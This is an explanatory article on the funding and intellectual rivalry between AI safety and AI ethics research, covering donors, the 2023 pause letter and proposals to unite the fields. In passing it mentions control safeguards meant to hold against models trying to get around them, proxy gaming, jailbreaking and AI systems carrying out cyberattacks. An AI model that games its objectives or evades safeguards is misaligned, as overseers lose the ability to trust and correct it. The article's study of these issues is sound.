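# Proposals to end the funding rivalry between AI safety and AI ethics

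## The two fields and who pays for them

AI safety and AI ethics are two research communities that study the harms of artificial intelligence. People in AI safety worry mainly about severe harm from advanced systems, including systems that escape human control. People in AI ethics mainly study the social effects of AI in use, such as discrimination, surveillance, poor working conditions and unaccountable power. The communities have different founders and donors, and members of each have often accused the other of diverting money and attention from the real problem. Since about 2018, some writers have argued that nobody has to choose between them. Since 2023, groups of foundations have also pooled money for AI in the public interest, most visibly in Humanity AI, a $500 million coalition launched in October 2025. Foundations can pool money without the two fields sharing it, and to tell whether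 the fields do, one has to know who funded each beforehand.

### Where the fields came from

AI safety began largely outside the universities. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence, meaning a machine more capable than people at any cognitive task. As Campos and Schiff recount in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, the staff came to think such a machine could seriously harm people or wipe them out, and from 2005 they worked on that danger instead. The organisation is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute brought the subject to Oxford, and his book *Superintelligence* (2014) made it widely known. Many early members of the field were transhumanists or belonged to the "rationalist" circle around Yudkowsky's writings. Effective altruists, who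 use evidence and calculation to decide where a donation or a career does the most good, came later and provided most of the money. The field also had early ties to industry through Yudkowsky, who introduced the founders of DeepMind to Peter Thiel, the company's first investor.

Safety researchers today typically do technical work on models. Staff at Redwood Research, for example, design safeguards meant to hold even when a model tries to get around them. Other researchers study what goes on inside a model, or test whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. A growing number work on policy.

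AI ethics has more conventional academic origins. Campos and Schiff trace it to engineering ethics, computing ethics and robot ethics, with branches in philosophy, sociology, economics and half a dozen other disciplines. Concern about autonomous weapons, job losses and biased algorithms drove its growth up to 2020. Its best-known work is probably Timnit Gebru and Joy Buolamwini's research on racial and gender bias in facial recognition. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Seek to Advance A.I. for Good* (2023) credits that research with persuading Amazon, IBM and other companies to pull back from the technology in 2020. An essay in Scientific American describes other problems typical of those the field studies: wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and management software that deprives workers of wages they are owed.

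The labels "safety" and "ethics" don't separate the two fields well. A wrongful arrest is a safety problem for the person arrested, and whether a company may risk human extinction is an ethical question. Campos and Schiff find that both communities' concerns include privacy, manipulation, misinformation, job losses and independent auditing, and they warn that their own descriptions mischaracterise many people in both. "Short-term" for ethics and "long-term" for safety are also poor labels, since biased systems will still be around in thirty years and many safety researchers expect a catastrophe within ten.

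### The pause letter of March 2023

The quarrel reached a wide public on 22 March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The institute called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not agree. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols. The signatories also wanted new regulators, watermarks on synthetic media, liability for harm and public money for technical safety research. The signatories named by Communications of the ACM included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, along with Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype and one of the largest donors to AI safety. The letter eventually gathered 31,810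 signatures.

Its opening sentence cites twelve works in a footnote. The first is "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the harms of ever larger language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. Campos and Schiff recall that Google had pushed Gebru to resign after asking her not to publish a paper on the problems of such models. The four authors were unhappy with the citation and responded on 31 March through the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru had founded after leaving Google. In DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, they argued that the harms of "so-called AI" are happening now and result from the acts of the people and corporations that deploy it. They said regulators should therefore focus on ensuring transparency and accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices.

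In the passage that Fox Business quoted in *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, the critics agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, including watermarking, and pointed out that they had proposed these in 2021. They objected to the "fearmongering and AI hype" around them. The two sides could therefore have supported many of the same policies, but they disagreed about where the danger comes from. The institute warned of "nonhuman minds" that might one day replace humanity. Its critics were concerned with the everyday harm done by ordinary companies, and thought that talk of minds let those companies escape blame.

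Within days, Mitchell told Reuters that the letter set priorities that suited the institute's supporters (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*). "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she said. The Musk Foundation was the institute's largest listed donor in 2021, giving about $4.2 million, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that Musk had no part in drafting the letter and that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, another researcher whom the institute had cited, fitted neither camp. She told Reuters that AI could worsen existential threats such as nuclear war without reaching human-level intelligence.

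Campos and Schiff think that such disputes over attention and funding turned a difference about priorities into lasting resentment. The complaint that work on existential risk takes resources from work on harms already under way, often called the distraction argument, is essentially a claim about budgets, so the budgets are worth examining.

### Money for AI safety

The largest donor by far is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. It mainly spends the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures. Campos and Schiff put its grants for reducing extreme AI risk at $330 million by 2023. According to Coefficient Giving's September 2026 post, *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million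 in 2025. It is on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million in August alone. Some of these commitments run for several years, so grantees will spend much less than $1 billion in 2026. Redwood Research, for example, will receive more than $70 million over two years, and the research group Epoch AI will receive $68 million over three.

AI is only part of what Coefficient funds. Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, an interview for the news site Semafor, reports that it is on track to give away $2 billion this year across all causes. That figure is plausible and may be low, because chief executive Alexander Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) put the 2025 total at over $1 billion, and he told Smith that spending so far in 2026 was already more than twice last year's. On these numbers, AI safety has grown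 from about a third of Coefficient's giving to about half. The rest goes to biosecurity, global health, farm animal welfare and other causes. In July 2026, GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) announced a $1 billion pledge from Coefficient for programmes that save and improve lives, though most of the money will presumably be given in later years.

Jaan Tallinn gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest from a platform for small grants, puts the fund's totals at $35 million in 2025 and $64 million in 2026. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, a breakdown on the Effective Altruism Forum, assigns about 86% of the 2025 money to AI, or roughly $30 million. Most of the 2026 increase comes from Moskovitz, the other large donor, who is paying $29.03 million of the main round. Tallinn is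 paying the remaining $34.10 million, about what he paid the year before.

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is harder to place in either field. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba wrote that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience. This covers defences against engineered pandemics, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and the effects of AI on young people. Model safety is clearly AI safety. Pandemics and cyberattacks are severe harms that AI could make more likely, so work on them is a borderline case, and research on children and chatbots is closer to AI ethics. Outsiders cannot divide the sum between the two fields, because the Foundation had still not published a list of recipients on 1 November, as Manifund notes. The Foundation's community grants do not count as AI safety funding. Its *Update on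 the People-First AI Fund* describes $40.5 million for 208 local organisations in the United States, a further $9.5 million, and another $50 million committed for 2026.

| Donor | AI safety, 2025 | AI safety, 2026 | All causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | Over $1 billion expected | About $2 billion expected in 2026 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | About $30 million | No breakdown yet | $64 million in 2026 |
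| OpenAI Foundation | None | An unknown part of $130 million or more | Over $1 billion planned in a year from mid-2026 |

All the rows in Manifund's table, including smaller funders, add up to about $570 million for 2025 and about $1.85 billion for 2026. Both sums are rough because many entries are best guesses and some money appears twice when one funder grants to another.

Far more money may be coming. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, whom Smith cites, estimated that stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Berger calculates that donors who spent a tenth of that each year would give around $40 billion, four or five times the Gates Foundation's annual budget. That was a projection made before either company had listed. Anthropic went public in November 2026, but wealth held in shares does not necessarily become grants,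 and nothing obliges the new donors to choose AI safety over other causes, such as malaria prevention or opera.

Some AI safety funders no longer regard cash as the main constraint. Muehlhauser (2026), of Coefficient, wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that dozens of philanthropists hope to deploy tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance within several years, but that too few people are available to vet the projects. A commenter was unconvinced and named five organisations that could each use another $10 million well. Muehlhauser replied that even good grantees can have funding gaps, partly because they want donors other than Coefficient and such donors are scarcer. If he is right about the bottleneck, at least some safety money goes unspent because there are too few grantmakers, and a grant to an ethics group would not have to displace a safety grant.

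### Money for AI ethics before late 2025

AI ethics never had a donor like Moskovitz, and its researchers mostly drew on university posts, public research grants and scattered gifts from older foundations with many other interests. The Chronicle of Philanthropy surveyed this funding in July 2023. DAIR had started with $3.7 million from the Ford, MacArthur and Rockefeller foundations, the Open Society Foundations and the Kapor Center. Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League had received at least $1.9 million. A joint ethics initiative of MIT and Harvard had $26 million to spend between 2017 and 2022, from backers including the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman. The Knight Foundation had just promised $30 million for an institute at Georgetown University.

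Omidyar Network, the philanthropic organisation of the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, added $30 million in December 2023. Axios' *Scoop* describes the purpose as putting immediate AI risks ahead of existential ones. Omidyar had commissioned focus groups that autumn, and participants wanted action on racial bias, deepfakes and intellectual property before action on extinction. The first recipients included Humane Intelligence, which audits AI systems, and the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the American trade union federation. The institute would bring workers' experiences of AI to legislators. The Collective Intelligence Project received money for "AI Alignment Assemblies", forums in which members of the public say what they want from AI. In November 2023, ten foundations had together promised more than $200 million for AI in the public interest. Omidyar's $30 million was the first of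 that money to go out, and it equalled about two months of Coefficient's 2024 spending on AI safety.

### Measuring the funding gap

It is hard to compare the two fields' total funding because estimates differ even for a single donor in a single year. Coefficient puts its AI safety commitments for 2025 at $351 million, while Manifund puts them at $409 million. The figures differ because Manifund adds a whole fund for global catastrophic risks to the AI fund and works from a public database that omits some grants.

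The uncertainty is much larger on the ethics side. The ethics grants that the Chronicle of Philanthropy itemised in 2023 come to about $65 million, including those to two small university centres that only partly concern AI. Open Philanthropy's $330 million by the same year would make the ratio five to one. The Chronicle also wrote that donors had committed "hundreds of millions" to ethical AI, which would make the fields about level and is the best evidence for anyone in AI safety who doubts that ethics is the poorer field. But its reporter used "ethical A.I." loosely, alongside "technology for good", and the larger sums in the article are for things like applying AI to science or helping charities adopt it, which few people in AI ethics would recognise as their field.

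AI companies also employ many safety researchers, but publish no comparable accounts of what they cost. They have paid for ethics work too, though less reliably. In the week after the pause letter, Fortune (2023) reported that Microsoft had dismissed its entire ethics and society team, while keeping an office that sets principles for responsible AI. Counting company money probably widens the gap between the fields, but counting public money could narrow it, since university salaries and research councils support a good deal of ethics scholarship that surveys of foundations miss. Governments also fund safety, however, and no public total separates the two fields.

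Some work cannot be assigned to either field. The same team may audit both a hiring system and a model's hacking skills. Omidyar paid for "alignment", a safety word, to steer attention away from existential risk. SFF, a fund devoted to humanity's survival, recommended $8.02 million through its "Fairness" track in 2026.

Safety donors say their field is short of money, but they usually compare it with something other than ethics. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) compares it with climate philanthropy, which it estimates is about twenty times as large. Safety could be underfunded by that measure and still have more money than ethics. Among private foundations, safety almost certainly has more funding than ethics in 2026, since one safety donor expects to commit over a billion dollars in a year and Humanity AI's entire pledge is half that. The size of the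 gap is unknown, and before about 2024, which field had more depends on whose definition of ethics one accepts.

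## The case for treating safety and ethics as one problem

Even if donors gave AI ethics more money, it would still compete with AI safety for the next grant. Since 2018, several academics and campaigners have argued that this competition is based on a mistake, though they disagree about what the mistake is. Some think safety researchers use too narrow a method or define their field too narrowly. Others would leave both fields as they are and ask them to cooperate on policy or campaign together against the AI companies.

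### A broader method

Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson made the argument about method in *AI safety on whose terms?*, published in Science in July 2023. Lazar is a philosopher at the Australian National University, and Nelson had been acting director of the White House science office. At the time, the British government was putting £100 million into a taskforce on large AI models, and companies that advertised their spending on AI safety were cutting the "trust and safety" teams that deal with harms from current products. Lazar and Nelson argued that the technical research then dominant in AI safety could not answer the most important questions. They thought the present and future dangers of advanced AI could be limited only by a sociotechnical approach, which studies an AI system together with the people, institutions and incentives around it.

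The case for treating safety and ethics as one problem is as much a criticism of AI safety as an attempt at reconciliation. Lazar and Nelson, in a passage quoted in *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* (Albergotti, 2024), warn that people use unchecked digital technology to pursue power and profit at the expense of human rights, social justice and democracy. They see protecting those values as part of making AI safe. This would mainly require safety researchers to change, since most people in AI ethics already work this way.

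A Stanford workshop that Lazar helped to organise that autumn gives a better idea of the research. One of the hosts described it in the McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society's *Toward a More Expansive Perspective on AI Safety*. Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT started from proxy gaming, a standard worry in AI safety. Engineers cannot write down everything that people want, so they train a system to maximise a measurable stand-in, and a capable system will push the stand-in up at the expense of whatever they left out. Hadfield-Menell concluded that more people should take part in developing AI. If only a few engineers choose the measure, they will tend to leave out other people's interests rather than their own.

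Deep Ganguli of Anthropic presented an experiment in which members of the public wrote a "constitution", a set of principles for training a language model. The resulting model did modestly better on tests of bias than one trained on principles written by researchers. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI cautioned that researchers are still unsure how to interpret the results of such training. Such training may also come too late to remove biases that a model absorbed from its original data.

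*Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety*, by Curtis, Iyer and colleagues, lists projects for putting the approach into practice, most of which came out of discussions at a 2023 workshop in Berkeley. One is to study AI accidents in their social setting. An engineer investigating an accident might ask only why the model failed, whereas a sociotechnical researcher would also ask why nobody was checking its output and who had pressed for an early release. Other projects would settle who is liable for damage, or make developers consult a wide range of people before they release a powerful system. The list leaves out ideas that won little support among the participants, so it mostly shows what people who already wanted to cooperate could agree on.

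### A broader definition

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) propose that a research project should count as AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. Under this definition, the field includes work on bias, privacy and misinformation as well as terrorism and loss of control. They contrast it with two narrower definitions that they find in practice. One limits AI safety to catastrophes from future systems. The other treats it as a branch of safety engineering, the discipline that identifies and reduces hazards in engineered systems.

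The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini ask which definition of AI safety would be most useful. They think a good definition should explain what existing safety research has in common, and that using it should lead to less harm. They point out that most technical safety research consists of experiments on current models and has no special connection to catastrophe. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training text contained both.

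Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare the definitions' effects by imagining three research communities. The first chooses projects only by how much harm they are likely to prevent. The second does the same but considers only future catastrophes, and the third considers only projects that use engineering methods. They expect the first to do best, because the others will reject some good projects without looking at them. This is hard to dispute if the people choosing can tell good projects from bad ones across the whole range, but grantmakers often can't, which is one reason they specialise.

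Suppose a team asks a safety fund for money to measure and reduce racial bias in a model that ranks job applicants. A fund focused only on future catastrophes would reject the application unless the team claimed that its methods would help control more advanced systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini regard this as gatekeeping. Two teams could run the same experiments, and only the one that already shared the funder's concerns would think to make that claim. A fund that used their definition would consider the application on its merits.

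That fund might still turn away a related project to give rejected applicants an explanation and a way to appeal, because its main aim would be justice for those applicants. Harding and Kirk-Giannini put some work of that sort outside AI safety, along with many questions about who may legitimately hold power, so even their broad definition does not cover all of AI ethics.

Eligibility also doesn't settle who gets the money. Suppose the hiring project would spare 2,000 people from wrongful rejection, and another team could use the same money to reduce the chance of human extinction by one in a billion. With about eight billion people alive, the second project would save eight lives in expectation, or 8,000 if the reduction were one in a million. Nobody can measure a probability that small, and even with a reliable figure, someone would have to weigh lost jobs against deaths. Harding and Kirk-Giannini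 respond to the worry that catastrophe research would suffer. They say it would lose only its automatic priority and would still come first if it prevented more harm, though they suspect it would not. A donor such as Coefficient Giving could adopt their definition, suspect that catastrophe research does prevent more harm, and keep making the same grants.

Some safety advocates reject the broader meaning of "safety". Eliezer Yudkowsky told Albergotti that keeping AI from killing everyone and making bank loans fair are different projects and need different names. He guessed that bias researchers wanted the broader meaning "in an effort to kill anti-extinction efforts". Nelson replied that academics and company trust and safety teams had always used the word broadly, and that the British government was the one trying to narrow it. The two seem to be describing different groups that used the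 same word.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that researchers on social harms and on catastrophic harms should publish in the same places, and that AI laboratories should not keep separate ethics and safety teams. They also want safety funders to be open to research that makes no claim about catastrophe.

### Cooperation without shared reasons

Earlier proposals asked for less. In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2018) called the two sides presentists and futurists. Baum suggested that a more important division, found on both sides, was between people who develop AI for its intellectual interest and "societalists", who want it to benefit society. Societalists who disagree about the future could still encourage more AI researchers to care about social effects, do technical work that makes any AI system safer, and press for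 lasting institutions to govern the technology. Baum advised them to emphasise near-term problems, which interest engineers and politicians more. Baum also hoped that some of the people they won over would come to care about the long term, which a presentist might reasonably see as recruitment for the futurists.

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, gave each side a reason to read the other's work. Policies and research directions chosen now could affect what happens when AI is far more capable, so anyone worried about that period should care about these choices. People working on immediate problems could in turn use the other side's forecasts and contingency plans.

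Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) show in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* that the terms "near-term" and "long-term" combine several distinctions. Researchers may study current systems or much more advanced ones, immediate effects or far-future ones, well-understood problems or speculative ones, and harms of every size or mainly the largest. A project can be near-term in one respect and long-term in another, such as a study of how biased algorithms in use today could entrench inequality for generations. Prunkl and Whittlestone feared that researchers who thought in terms of two camps would neglect such subjects.

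Prunkl and Whittlestone did not expect clearer terms to make everyone agree. Some people think the worst off should come first, and others think future people matter as much as those alive today. People also disagree about how fast AI will progress and whether anyone can do useful work now on problems that may arise later. Prunkl and Whittlestone asked researchers to state these assumptions openly and to find out what the other side assumes.

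Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, proposed a way to work together while such disagreements last. They borrowed the legal idea of an "incompletely theorised agreement", in which people agree on what to do without agreeing on why. Judges, for instance, can reach the same verdict while holding different theories of law. Stix and Maas think this could work in several areas, including disinformation. For example, both the signatories of the 2023 pause letter and their critics favoured requiring companies to watermark AI-generated images and video. An ethics researcher might support this rule because deepfakes humiliate people and mislead voters now, and a safety researcher because a public that cannot agree on basic facts would handle a crisis over advanced AI badly. Legislators could draft the rule without the two agreeing on a reason for it.

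Agreements like this are fragile once the details matter. If the legislator offers to drop the watermarks in exchange for mandatory tests of dangerous capabilities, the two researchers will have to go back to their reasons and may disagree. The method also suits policies better than budgets, because a researcher can easily endorse a second policy but a foundation can spend each dollar only once.

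### A coalition against the companies

Gideon Futerman, whose field was solar geoengineering, wanted far more than cooperation on selected policies. In March 2023 Futerman argued that both kinds of harm come from the power of a few AI companies to make decisions for everyone else without oversight. On this view it hardly matters whether language models are "stochastic parrots" or close to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), because the same companies are responsible and similar measures would restrain them. The measures Futerman listed included limits on computing power, competition law, liability for harmful outputs and copyright suits, all intended to slow or stop research on the most advanced systems. Futerman cited solar geoengineering as a precedent, saying that much smaller coalitions had held up its development for at least a decade.

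The argument fits some harms better than others. A few companies do build the most advanced models, and many other products depend on those models. But an employer can discriminate using simple software from a small supplier, which a halt to frontier research would not prevent. A coalition may also discourage new ideas, since members may stop saying things that their allies find strange. Futerman expected the opposite, because a wider range of thinkers would allow new ideas to develop.

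Futerman also raised the possibility of suing the companies over the risks they say they are creating. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the Alliance for Secure AI asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). The four advocacy groups' complaint cites both documented cyberattacks by AI systems and company leaders' warnings that the technology could someday destroy humanity. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the groups are suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, and that the practices they call unlawful include building superintelligence and letting AI systems improve themselves. The OpenAI Foundation,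 which funds work on AI's harms, is also a defendant.

Swenson describes the plaintiffs as online safety and consumer groups. If so, campaigners with a much wider agenda are now willing to argue in court from the worst fears of AI safety researchers, as Futerman hoped they would. The case is weaker evidence that the two research communities have joined forces, since neither is a party to it. A court order against new models would also do little for people who face unfair treatment from existing ones.

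### More than two camps

Proposals for an alliance between AI safety and AI ethics assume that there are two camps. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, think this misdescribes the range of opinion. People disagree about whether AI will soon do most paid work, whether freely downloadable models are dangerous, whether the AI companies' power is undemocratic, and how far anyone can steer technology. A person's answer to one of these questions is a poor guide to their answers to the others. Someone can fear losing control of AI, distrust the large companies and still want models to be open. Security professionals, open-source developers and people in poorer countries also have views and interests that fit neither stereotype.

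Bristow and colleagues do find real differences between the communities. Safety researchers think it much more likely that AI will escape human control. They also tend to favor benefiting the greatest number of people, including future generations, while ethics researchers give priority to people who already carry the heaviest burdens. The danger is that people sort into two teams, as they did over climate change, and stop listening to each other. Bristow and colleagues suggest, among other remedies, testing disputed claims empirically and publicly acknowledging when the other side is right. The subject was sensitive enough that they withheld some references and the names of everyone who commented on the draft.

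Olle Häggström, a mathematician whose sympathies are mostly with AI safety, argues in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024) that a crucial factual question in the disagreement is whether existential risk from AI is real. If it is a "ghost story", as the AI ethicist Meredith Whittaker has called it, there is a strong case for spending the money on something else, but if it is real, attempts to silence safety researchers are a serious mistake. He believes that it is real and complains that ethicists rarely explain where the arguments for it fail. He then speculates about the psychology behind their dismissals, which is unlikely to persuade many of them.

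Häggström nevertheless considers the two fields natural allies against accelerationists, who want companies to develop AI with few restrictions. Other alliances are possible. In a 2023 public debate, the accelerationist Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, whom Häggström classes as an AI ethicist, argued together against Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark. Some ethicists regard safety researchers and accelerationists as essentially the same group. Häggström rejects this view but grants that it has some support, because the heads of the leading laboratories profess concern for safety while racing to develop AI.

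### Ranking priorities when money is short

All these writers think the usual division between the fields hides a good deal of common ground, and most expect researchers on both sides to support many of the same policies. The agreement is less impressive than it seems from the number of papers, because some of the same people were involved in more than one. Lazar commented on Harding and Kirk-Giannini's draft, and Kirk-Giannini and Thorburn both worked on the research agenda by Curtis and colleagues.

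The proposals also give incompatible advice. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want laboratories to merge their ethics and safety teams, while Bristow and colleagues suggest that institutions assign different concerns to different departments. Futerman's coalition would treat the AI companies as opponents, yet researchers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind presented work at the Stanford workshop. Prunkl and Whittlestone want people to state their reasons openly, while Stix and Maas show how much people can do without agreeing on their reasons.

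Nobody in this debate has removed the need to rank priorities when money is short. Separate departments still need someone to set their budgets. A single ranking by harm prevented is possible in principle, but it depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how much weight the worst off should get, the questions the two communities disagree on most. A foundation can put off the choice by paying for work that serves both, such as research on liability or AI accidents, and this is sensible while good projects of that kind lack funding. But a foundation that funded only such work would turn down both the appeals process for rejected job applicants and theoretical research on the goals of a superintelligent system.

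## Objections to joining the two fields, and the evidence

The objections come from both fields. Some people in AI ethics say the two were never one field, and that AI safety takes money and attention from people whom AI is already harming. Some in AI safety think work on preventing catastrophe would suffer if "safety" came to cover every harm that software can do.

### Separate origins

In July 2023 Emily Bender, who co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots", objected to talk of a "schism" between AI safety and AI ethics, calling it ahistorical because the two had never been a single community. The history mostly supports her, because the two fields took shape separately. They do have common roots, however. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) traces both to the same older disciplines, including technology ethics and safety engineering.

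Bender also dismissed the powerful machines that safety researchers fear as a fantasy. That part of her argument has held up poorly, because AI systems have now carried out documented cyberattacks, and it is reasonable to ask what more capable ones could do. Separate origins are also weak evidence about whether two fields should work together. Chemistry and biology developed separately too, and biochemists combine them successfully.

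Whether the researchers collaborate now matters more. Roytburg and Miller (2026), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tried to measure this with 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They labelled each paper by counting its safety and ethics keywords, and each author by the labels of their papers. They left out authors with only one paper, linked those who had written a paper together, and found that 83.1% of the links joined two people on the same side. If the labels had nothing to do with who worked with whom, the figure would be about 50%.

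Roytburg and Miller also measured how far apart the two groups are in co-authorship. A researcher's co-authors are one step away, the co-authors' other co-authors are two steps away, and so on. Of all pairs of a safety researcher and an ethics researcher, 16.9% were within five steps of each other. When they randomly shuffled the safety and ethics labels among the same people, 21.5% were.

The difference in steps is modest, and the 83.1% is weaker evidence than it looks. Of the 4,564 authors in the network, 51% had used keywords from both fields and counted as "mixed". Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1% as collaborations between people who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics. But two people who write a paper together cannot belong exclusively to opposite fields, because the paper counts towards both their labels. The links between the fields must therefore involve mixed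 authors, presumably sorted by which way they lean. A joint paper also makes its authors' labels more alike, so the method produces some of the agreement between collaborators, and shuffling the labels does not correct for that. However, using a keyword is weak evidence of commitment to a field, so the 51% probably overstates how many people work in both.

Roytburg and Miller also conclude that the connection between the fields is extremely fragile, but most of the fragility seems to come from how AI researchers collaborate in general, with a few prolific people linking many others, and little of it from the divide. They base their conclusion on the best-connected 1% of authors, who lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the fields, but the figure is still 52.9% when the field labels are shuffled. When they removed the 50 best-connected authors, the figure fell to 13.2% in the real network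 and 14.1% in the shuffled one.

There is still decent evidence that researchers mostly write with people from their own field. Roytburg and Miller recommend joint conference tracks with reviewers from both sides. They also want shared benchmarks, such as a test that a model passes only if it treats different groups equally and resists "jailbreaking" (the use of prompts to get a model past its safeguards). Finally, they suggest that the fields borrow each other's methods. Ethics researchers could use interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, to look for the sources of bias. Safety researchers could draw on the ethics field's experience of consulting the public when deciding which values a model should follow. Borrowing methods is probably the easiest place to start, since a researcher can adopt a technique without joining the other field.

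### Shared topics

Researchers can also study the same problems without writing papers together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared the content of 3,555 papers, about half from each field. The ethics papers came from the field's two main conferences. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh took the safety papers from an existing collection and from the output of 35 laboratories and individual researchers, including preprints.

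They found seven kinds of risk that both fields study:

- models that nobody can interpret or explain
- badly specified requirements
- unreliable benchmarks
- weak governance
- undisclosed training data
- systems that fail when conditions change
- malicious use

Researchers in the two fields often ask different questions about the same risk. An ethics researcher might want a bank's software to give rejected applicants an explanation they can act on, while a safety researcher might want to understand a model's internal workings well enough to notice when it is about to do something dangerous. Some topics have spread from one field to the other. Papers on jailbreaking, long a safety subject, now appear at ethics conferences.

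The two fields can come to study similar topics without writing more papers together. For example, a safety team and an ethics team can read the same preprint on jailbreaking and each publish a follow-up with their usual colleagues at their usual conference. Those papers would add no link between the fields in Roytburg and Miller's co-authorship network.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh then asked how each paper treats the other field. A language model scored the papers on how seriously they discuss the other field's positions and on how far they combine the two fields' concerns. These scores gave four modes of engagement:

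| Mode | How the paper treats the other field | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Barely discusses it and combines little with it | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Includes its concerns but avoids the disagreements | 72 |
| Critical bridging | Discusses the disagreements and looks for joint work | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | Rejects its way of framing the problem | 32 |

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classify 95.4% of the papers as disengaged, and define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage. But their scoring cannot distinguish a refusal from a paper to which the subject was not relevant, such as a study of how a vision model performs on noisy images. Open hostility is rare in print, though more common in ethics papers (1.48%) than in safety papers (0.34%). Attempts at bridging are somewhat more common in safety papers.

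These numbers are rough. One author assigned the risk categories from titles and abstracts, and nobody checked them independently. The language model's scores agreed only moderately with the human annotators' scores until the annotators read the model's explanations and changed some of their own judgements. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also excluded work labelled "sociotechnical AI safety", the approach Lazar and Nelson recommend, though one would expect much of that work to bridge the two fields.

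The overlap between the two fields looks much smaller when their papers are compared by who gets hurt. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences, of which 2,182 were about safety and 4,226 about ethics. Among the ethics papers, 78% mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 11% of the safety papers. Eight safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that some of this difference arises because they defined safety narrowly and assigned most research on social bias to ethics.

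Their finding about safeguards is harder to dismiss. Several papers show that safeguards such as filters for toxic language work badly for speakers of African American English, and all of these papers were presented as ethics research. An engineer who tunes such a filter and reads only the safety literature may never learn about the problem. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list conflicts between safeguards among the best opportunities for joint work. This seems right whether or not the fields share a history or their members like each other.

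### Money and attention for present harms

Timnit Gebru made the best-known case for the distraction argument in a December 2022 essay for Wired, *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'*. As Roytburg and Miller summarise it, the distraction mostly hurts people from marginalised groups, who must wait for justice until someone has dealt with a speculative danger.

Besides complaining about grants, ethics researchers think safety researchers have been better at recruiting students, placing sympathisers in influential jobs and shaping how governments respond, according to Bristow and colleagues. Some safety researchers deny that there is any imbalance. The safety researcher Max Tegmark, whose institute published the pause letter, said in a 2023 interview that "once we're all extinct, you know, all these other issues cease to even matter". Silva and Oduro quote this as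 an example of the reasoning that keeps racism off the agenda. *Big bang, low bar* (2024) quotes the editors of Nature, who belong to neither camp, as complaining in 2023 that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, worried that accepting "safety" as the goal of policy would limit what campaigners could ask for, even if the term covered all the harms they cared about. Brian Chen is policy director of Data & Society, a research institute in New York where Oduro also works. He was responding to a speech in which Vice President Kamala Harris defined AI safety to include threats to individuals and communities as well as to humanity, a definition many campaigners welcomed.

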